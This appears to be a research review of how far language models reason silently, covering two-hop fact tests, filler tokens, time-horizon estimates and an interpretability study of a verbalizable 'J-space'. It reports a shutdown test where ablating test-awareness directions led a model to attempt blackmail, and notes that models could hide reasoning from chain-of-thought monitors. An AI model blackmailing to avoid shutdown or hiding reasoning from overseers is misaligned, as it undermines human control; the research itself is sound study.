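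Words have an advantage that the bit count leaves out. When a model writes "4", the next pass starts from exactly the same embedding, however uncertain or imprecise the final vector was. If the model feeds back the vector itself, small errors go with it. In a bound that Yuan and colleagues give for repeated operations, an error of ε in each step can grow to

cᵏ · ε

after k steps, where c is larger than 1. With c = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 after 50 steps. A model could prevent this by learning to pull its vectors back towards a limited number of distinct states, but it would then give up much of the extra capacity.

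Feeding back vectors instead of written tokens also doesn't change which problems a model can solve when the number of steps can be polynomial in n. Written tokens are already enough to solve every problem in P, and each pass that feeds back a vector takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes can't solve anything outside P. Vectors can still reduce the number of steps needed.

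## How much do current models reason without writing it down?

A model with 32 layers has room for several dependent steps in one forward pass, but training may not teach it to take them. Researchers measure how many steps models take by making them answer without a chain of thought. Most of these experiments use questions that combine facts. Others use many kinds of problems and compare them by how long a person would need to solve them.

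### The two-hop test

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two look-ups, or *hops*. The model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he was married to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, which connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers also ask about each fact separately. If a model knows both facts but gets the combined question wrong, it has failed to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes this failure as common, even in models that get the same questions right when they write out the steps.

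A right answer is harder to interpret. Many texts about "Imagine" also mention Yoko Ono, so a model could link the song to Ono without using Lennon. It may also have seen the question and its answer in training. Nobody can reliably remove all such shortcuts from trillions of words of training text.

### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing facts about 693 trios such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then trained four existing models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, using 30 phrasings of each. For 450 of the trios, the training data also contained the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 trios.

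The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four performed at chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the right city was hardly more probable than a city taken from another question.

The result changed when the two facts appeared together. Llama 3 8B got some two-hop questions right when both facts of a trio were in the same training document. It also got some right with no extra training when the prompt listed both facts along with those of ten other trios. The same-document result is ambiguous, because a model trained on documents where "Russ" and "Showing" always appear together can learn to link them directly, without using "Hay".

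The best evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the steps came from mixing invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, then asked when her favourite language was released. No text had ever connected her with the release year. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It therefore combined the facts in very roughly a third of the cases where it knew both.

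### Where the second look-up has to happen

Suppose a model works out in layer 20 that Lennon performed "Imagine", but the weights that store his marriage are in layer 10. The forward pass has already gone past the layer it needs to look up his spouse. The model has to identify Lennon, the bridge entity, early enough for this second look-up to happen in a later layer.

Experiments on real models support this account. Biran and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), located the bridge entity in early layers and the second look-up in later ones. They corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers by copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the bridge.

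Storing the facts in the wrong order across layers can't be the only problem, though. If a model stored invented facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, yet Balesni and colleagues' models did no better than guessing. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces, but this didn't help.

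Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch on made-up facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, and two-hop questions built from some of the facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second step in a training question. If that fact had only appeared on its own, the model kept failing however long it trained.

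In the earlier example, when the model is asked "Where was Hay born?", it has already found the answer, Showing, by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues could imitate this part of the computation almost perfectly with a single linear function. But when the question is about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the model has found only Hay by layer 5. The upper layers now have to look up a birthplace, which they never had to do for the simpler question. When the researchers trained the upper layers on these facts directly, using internal vectors as input instead of words, the model did much better on the questions it had been failing. The failure was therefore a limit of learning, since eight layers are enough for the task but training on separate facts doesn't store them in the layers that carry out the second step.

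### A bridge in the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues also suspected that two-hop questions are hard partly because the model has to use one kind of vector where it has learned to expect another. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training shapes its vector for Hay to make the output layer produce the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the embedding of "Hay" in the text. To work out where Russ's spouse was born, it has to use the first kind of vector in place of the second.

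*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this mismatch in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice. Looping solves the storage problem, because every fact the model could use in the first pass is available again in the second. They made up two groups of 500 entities and trained the model on individual facts about both groups, but included two-hop questions about only one. The model then correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about that group and 8.3% of those about the other.

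The bridge was present in both groups, since the output layer gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 after the first pass. Yet the cosine between the vector and the bridge's own embedding was only about 0.3. Both can be true because a high probability only requires the bridge to score well above every other token, and the vector can still contain a lot unrelated to the bridge.

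To test whether this mattered, Fu and colleagues changed the vector between the two passes, without any further training:

x ← (1 − α) · x + α · e

Here e is the rescaled embedding of the token that the output layer ranked highest, and α sets how much of it to mix in. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the harder group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, it was close to 100% for both groups.

The correction adds no information, since e is calculated from x. The model had the bridge and knew the second fact, but the bridge was in a form that the second pass couldn't use, so this was a usage limit. The result also shows that a probe can read information the model can't use, since the probe read the bridge perfectly while the model's accuracy was 8%.

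Fu and colleagues used this result to design DiscoLoop, an architecture that adds a decoded embedding to the vector after each loop. It reached near-perfect accuracy in far fewer training steps, and it also did better than other looped models when trained on ordinary text. Writing the bridge down has a similar effect in an ordinary model, because the next forward pass starts from the word's embedding. Nobody has shown that large models without loops fail at two-hop questions because of this mismatch, although it would explain why putting facts into the right layers didn't help Llama 3 8B.

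### When the answer comes before the bridge

If a model looks facts up one after another, the bridge should be readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They copied vectors from each question into a placeholder in another prompt and let the model continue the text, which shows what the vector encodes. The table gives the average earliest layer at which they could read each entity in Llama 3 8B. They read the bridge at the last token of the question's subject ("Imagine" in the Lennon example) and the final answer at the last token of the question.

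| Question | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, the bridge appears before the answer it should lead to, as expected. With four, the answer appears first, which Liu and colleagues call *layer-order inversion*. They propose that early layers recall many entities loosely connected with the question, and that attention in later layers picks out the right one. On this account, early recall works somewhat like intuition, and it mattered more in the weaker model and in questions with more hops.

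Readings from such early layers are noisy, though the inversion for four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful ones. Using only questions that the models got right may also favour those whose wording suggests the answer, which a model may get right even if it can't follow a chain of four facts. So inversion doesn't overturn the account of two-hop questions, but it makes a correct answer to a four-hop question poor evidence of four silent steps.

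### Longer chains in newer models

The models in these studies are small or old. By January 2026, newer ones could combine well-known facts much more often. Ryan Greenblatt, whose tests Brauer and colleagues cite, used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The facts are linked only by a number, so a model is unlikely to have read the combination somewhere. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

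GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to use a workaround and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

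Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included tables with all the facts, and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two-hop or three-hop questions and answered more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly.

### Filler tokens

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 depended on prompts that counted from 1 to 300 after each question, before the model had to answer. Without the counting, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions.

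Such *filler tokens* contain no information about the question, but each one adds a position where the model can process the question further. They don't add serial depth. The prompt fixes the tokens in advance, so nothing the model computes in its last layer can feed back into its first. Perhaps the extra positions let the model attempt a look-up several times in parallel, or finish each look-up in fewer layers.

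Greenblatt found the effect in mathematics too, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Three hundred words of the dummy text "lorem ipsum" worked just as well, and so did showing the problem five times. The next table gives results for randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

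| Model | Problem only | Counting to 100 | Problem shown ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to benefit measurably. Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than counting, which helped Gemini 3 Pro with two-hop questions but made it much worse at arithmetic.

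### What happens on the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models processed filler. One task was to add two numbers recalled from memory, as in "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80). Another was to solve a short system of equations, where the prompt contains everything the model needs. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% on the equations, but only from 21% to 24% on the sums. The filler had to come after the question because a token can only draw on earlier tokens.

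The logit lens made the intermediate results readable at the filler positions. In the tungsten example, 74 would be easiest to read at the first few dots and 6 at later ones, while 80 would appear in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got a sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the total wasn't, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

A transplant experiment showed that the model uses what it computes at the filler dots. The researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They copied the stored attention data for the dots from the first question into the second, changing nothing else. The first question's answer typically rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases.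 For the equations, this happened in only about 6% of cases. The filler positions therefore influence the answer without fully determining it, which makes sense because the model can still read the original question.

Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing what they were. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average over many questions, and gave the 50 strongest tokens to another language model to interpret. That model identified the right values 82 to 94% of the time. In control tests, it chose among values that were in the list rather than solving the problem itself. The method worked on tasks that split neatly into a few results, each with a name or number, and might do worse on reasoning that doesn't pass through such results.

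Filler seems to spread a single pass over more positions. In the equations, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across layers with filler as without it. When the model wrote out its steps, each result appeared just before the point where the model wrote it down. Filler that a model produces itself can also help. When told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from about 29% to 39% with dots and 46% with counting.

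The benefit of filler varies a lot between tasks. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy nearly doubled on the equations but did not clearly improve on Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions.

### How long would a person need?

Hops measure only one kind of difficulty. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, use human time instead, which lets them compare problems of many kinds. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and prevented the models from reasoning before they answered. For each model, they fitted a curve to the probability p of a right answer on a question that takes a person time t:

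p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log t)))

The *time horizon* is the t at which p is one half, so log t = a/b. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, which means the model has an even chance of immediately answering a question that would take a person about three minutes with a calculator, pencil and paper.

The horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Over four years, the horizon would grow about 430-fold at the fast end of that interval and about 4-fold at the slow end. At the central estimate, it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. An earlier study found faster growth on software tasks where models can write out their reasoning, with the horizon doubling every 182 days.

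Some of the human times were measured, but others were estimated by Claude Opus 4.7. As a check, Ward and colleagues measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve a question in eight attempts. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days. The trend was also roughly the same when they used only questions with measured human times.

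We can't infer how many serial steps a model needs from the three minutes a task takes a person, because the person may spend most of that time on multiplications that a model can do in parallel, or on trying to remember something the model has memorised. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall. They also consider their figures a lower bound on hidden reasoning, because forcing an immediate answer may disadvantage models, and because a model could learn to hide reasoning in harmless-looking text.

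*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports UK AI Security Institute results on a separate scale for mathematics alone. Without writing down steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models the institute had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes.

### Why some models still fail at two hops

An average over many tasks can hide complete failures. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether a given digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. When the model answered without written steps, its accuracy was close to chance. They also trained a smaller model to solve such problems in writing and probed its vectors as it worked through the list. The probe predicted the final answer with about 50% accuracy until the model had counted the last digit, then with over 90%.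 The TC0 theorem doesn't explain the failure without written steps, because constant-depth circuits with majority gates can tell odd from even. It looks more like a learning limit, though Xu and colleagues connect such failures with the theoretical limits on transformers.

Even a model with billions of parameters can fail at two-hop reasoning when it doesn't write down the intermediate step. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and mostly on a trillion tokens each. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, including 1987 for Ann. Three more sentences linked other people to these three, for example by saying that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". The prompt contained every fact it needed, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3%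 of the time.

No model reliably did better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, scoring about 50%, as would a model that followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

This is less at odds with the other results than it seems. Allen-Zhu tested models after their initial training on text but before any training on instructions or reasoning. They had also seen far less text than commercial models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, trained on about 15 times as many tokens. Since 32 layers are plenty for two look-ups, the models again failed because they hadn't learned the skill. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well acquire it, and recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training rather than trying to teach the skill at the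 end.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also reports that models reason better without written steps when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to the architecture help. If so, the ability should keep growing as developers improve initial training, even if nobody tries to teach models to reason silently.

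## Does a model's silent reasoning run on words?

A model that answers without writing out its steps often still goes through intermediate results that researchers can read. For example, when DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers over a row of dots, the logit lens picked up both numbers as tokens at the dots. Models may reason silently in something close to words, but these readings can't establish that, because the logit lens gives every reading as tokens and would produce words whatever form the reasoning took.

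In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a much more detailed study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that Claude models do much of their silent multi-step reasoning with a small set of directions, each linked to a token the model might say. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a few selected contents available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models experience anything, and their findings about reasoning don't depend on it.

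### From a small change to a list of tokens

The study's main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a vector in a middle layer affects what the model says later. Suppose we add a small change δ to the vector x at layer l and position t. The final vector at the same position or a later one, t′, then changes by approximately

A δ

where A is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the final vector changes as number j of the middle vector changes.

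Each Jacobian belongs to one text and one pair of positions, so it mixes a direction's usual effect with whatever use the model is making of it in that text. To isolate the usual effect, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

J₍ₗ₎ = average of A over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t

Suppose one direction raises the score of "spider" by 1, 2 and 3 in three passages, while another raises it by 3 in the first, lowers it by 3 in the second and leaves it unchanged in the third. Their average effects are 2 and 0, so only the first direction counts as a general disposition to output "spider".

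The lens then uses J₍ₗ₎ in place of all the remaining layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of token i is

sᵢ = wᵢ · J₍ₗ₎x = vᵢ · x

where wᵢ is the token's row in the output layer and vᵢ = J₍ₗ₎ᵀwᵢ is its *J-lens vector*. Ranking the scores gives a list of tokens that the vector x disposes the model to say, now or later. If J₍ₗ₎ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

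The difference matters most in the earlier middle layers. For a question with the planet Mars as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until later layers, where it found "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens, which learns its corrections by predicting the model's output, gave "red" as its top reading from about 38% of the way through the model, without first showing "color" or "Mars".

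Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, explains this last result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. A fitted correction learns which outputs usually follow from a given vector, including results the model has yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the vector contains now.

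### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors together can usually produce any vector at all. Being a sum of J-lens vectors is therefore nothing special. Being a sum of only a few is. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* of a layer as all the vectors of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where the v's are any k J-lens vectors, none of the weights c is negative, and k is small, typically no more than 25. The J-space part of a vector x is the sum of this kind that comes closest to x, and the rest is what remains after subtracting it.

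They chose 25 because, in the median case, about that many J-lens vectors improve the approximation more than random directions do. The number varies with the text, so 25 isn't a maximum. Together, these vectors account for less than 10% of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions explain.

A single word can activate several related directions, so 25 active directions don't amount to 25 separate thoughts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study's main model, had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens gave "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the list consisted of unrelated words, the lens could detect only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

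The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and become predictions of the next token in the last few. An experiment that didn't rely on the lens suggests the first boundary is real. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", the researchers replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the internal vector shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the vector for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

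### Soccer, rugby and spiders

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers exchange one concept for another. They find the amounts a and b of two J-lens vectors v₁ and v₂ that best describe x in the plane of those two vectors, then swap the amounts:

x ← x + (b − a)v₁ + (a − b)v₂

Everything outside that plane stays the same. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens gave "Soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

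This result isn't surprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. Intermediate steps that never appear in the output provide a better test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without mentioning it. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned last word "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word, so that "the coming fight" became "the morning light".

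On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concept worked earlier than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the explanation that the concept swap works only because the vector for a concept such as "ant" already contains some of the vector for its answer, "6". If that were the reason, both swaps should work at the same depth. Nanda finds this persuasive, but saw less separation between the two swaps when repeating the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On some prompts there, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept.

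The researchers also tested whether other directions would work as well. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's internal vectors over suitable prompts and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each concept vector into its J-space part and the rest, and repeated the swaps with each part. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and 10 to 15% in the two-hop task.

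| What they swapped | Naming task: new item among the top five answers | Two-hop task: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows whether the rest of the vector has an effect on its own. Changing it could lead later layers to work out the new concept and add it to the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, most of the remaining effect disappeared. The naming task favours the J-space by design, so the two-hop column is stronger evidence that a small part of the vector carries the step that later layers use.

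Longer calculations show the same pattern. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 pushed the answer towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 pushed it towards 70, which is 63 + 7. So the later layers calculated with the new number rather than copying it into the answer.

### One edit, several questions

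Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, describes a test in which the same France-to-China swap changed four answers: the capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan. If the model stored a separate copy of "France" for each kind of question, changing one copy would have affected only one of these answers.

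Results were less uniform in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question, with 12 swaps per kind, for a total of 192 trials. The swap put the expected new answer first in 76 trials, including 42 of the 48 for countries but none of the 48 for number words. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total number of successes to 101.

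Swaps mostly failed where the original concept's J-lens vector was weakly present before the swap. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them within it along directions that don't match their tokens. The swaps of 21 and 42 in the arithmetic problem succeeded, so the method works for at least some numbers. The test is good evidence that the model uses one shared representation to answer many questions about a country, but it doesn't establish this for concepts in general.

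### Still fluent in Spanish

A model needs to recognise Spanish both to name the language of a Spanish passage and to continue it, but the two tasks seem to use that information differently. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" with "French" in the vectors for the question that accompanied the passage. The model then called the passage French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

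The language's name appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so a reading alone doesn't show that the model is using a concept. The swap also left the passage's own vectors unchanged, and the model could have continued in Spanish by using them. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether continuation uses the J-space at earlier positions.

In a second experiment, a model's count of the characters in a line entered the J-space only when the researchers asked about it. The model needs this count to break lines at a regular width, but the lens did not detect it while the model was continuing a text. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number tokens appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The swap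 did not affect where the model broke lines.

A concept in the J-space can also help a model avoid a word. One prompt described a country with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to fail the second by saying "France". Removing it from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

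### Removing the J-space

To see what a model can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens so that it could still produce them. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, while most predictions on ordinary text were much less affected.

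Without an intact J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher, scoring below the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold information that the J-space would otherwise have to carry. Writing also lets the model use all its layers again for each step, which could help.

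The researchers describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible, but this distinction doesn't always predict the results. Performance fell on open-ended quiz questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, although both test recall. One possible reason is that removing directions for words does more damage when a model has to produce a particular word than when it picks an option. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a task will need the J-space.

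### Judgements that never reach the page

The lens also detects assessments that don't appear in a model's reply. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs after the directions were removed.

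Another experiment changed the J-space through training. If a model reasons silently with things it might say, teaching it to say something different should also change how it behaves when it stays silent. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with thoughts about honesty and other principles. They didn't train it to behave better in the tasks themselves.

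They then tested the model on 27 cases in which it had to report, without being asked to reflect, on the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Training reduced the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second benchmark, where the model was instructed to deceive users, training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing such directions raised it to 0.23, but also made the untrained model more deceptive, and much of the improvement from training remained.

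### One workspace or many useful directions?

The study's critics mostly accept that the J-space matters, but disagree about what it is. In the invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest, for which they consider the evidence strong, is that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The strongest is that this stream works like the workspace in the neuroscientific theory, which links specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

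They find the evidence for a unified stream suggestive but inconclusive. J-lens vectors have unusually wide effects. In the middle layers, the part of each layer that processes each position separately amplifies them about ten times as strongly as random directions. But the lens selects directions that affect the output, so they would probably be influential even if each worked through its own mechanism.

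Attention provides better evidence of a shared mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. They then planted a concept in the model's vectors and asked the model what it noticed. Switching off these heads reduced the share of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues note that the researchers selected these heads by their average performance, so some may copy only part of the J-space.

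In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but also list differences from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through loops between regions, whereas information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers during a pass. The J-space also has no dedicated neurons, because its directions share units with everything else.

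They also questioned whether its capacity is really limited, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. In later experiments, when Sonnet 4.5 had to solve a small arithmetic problem while copying an unrelated sentence, the answer appeared among the lens's top five tokens in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to think about an unrelated concept. Dehaene and Naccache accept this drop as a sign of limited capacity, but say it remains unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

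Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B matters because most of the study's experiments used models whose weights are not public. Nanda reports reproducing the core claims and is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but not that every detail of the account is right or holds for other models. In Qwen, the lens also showed Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, which the original study hadn't described. Preliminary evidence suggests that the directions for these characters affect how the model processes the sentence.

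### Words or concepts?

These experiments don't show that models think in words. The lens has one direction for each token, so if the vocabulary splits "photosynthesis", the lens finds only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built directions for about 12,700 whole words, using the model's average vector just before each word would naturally appear. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German, but swapping the directions for the names' first tokens did not. The model therefore used a representation of the whole name, even though its vocabulary had no single token for it.

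The directions also aren't tied to the words of one language, and are better described as concepts that have names than as words. When the model gave the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers, and swapping it with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". One sparse autoencoder feature read out as "limit" in several languages, and responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" where the word "limit" wasn't about to appear.

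Much of what a model represents doesn't correspond to a few tokens. Excluding the sparse autoencoder features that produce the next token, at most about 15% of those in the middle layers corresponded to a few tokens. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. Some meaningful properties can also stay outside the J-space. When the model continued a passage in British spelling, it wrote "colour", although the name of the dialect hardly appeared in the lens. In the arithmetic problem, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space.

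Even within the J-space, the Jacobian lens gives a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model connects them. A separate method, which trains other models to describe the vectors in short phrases, found "blackmail him by revealing" where the lens had found only "black". But the describing model may have combined several concepts into that phrase itself, so the result doesn't show that the original model reasons in phrases.

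The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that some silent steps, especially those that combine facts or follow unusual instructions, depend on directions close to those that would make the model name the concept. Nanda suggests a possible reason. When many parts of a network need to use the concept "basketball", it helps if they all use the same direction for it. One of those uses is saying the word, so training may gradually align the shared direction with the word's direction in the output layer.

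Gurnee and colleagues likewise suspect that models favour nameable concepts because they can act only by producing tokens, or because most of their input is also text. If the output explains the preference, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace, which a lens based on words could easily miss.

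## Can interpretability show that a model lacks a concept?

The Jacobian lens showed no character count while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text, yet the model still broke the lines in the right places. Anyone relying on the lens alone would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't tracking the number of characters.

Researchers can show that a model has a concept by finding one pattern that carries the information and affects the output when they change it. They would have to rule out every such pattern to show that the concept is absent, in every layer and at every position, on every task that might call for it. Nobody can test them all, so the strength of the evidence for absence depends on which possibilities researchers have ruled out.

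### When a probe finds nothing

Suppose a linear probe on a model trained on English text can't classify passages by whether they imply light or dark blue. The model may not distinguish the two shades, or the probe may have failed for another reason.

The simplest is a lack of data. On n test passages, half of each shade, the accuracy of a guessing probe typically strays from 50% by

0.5 / √n

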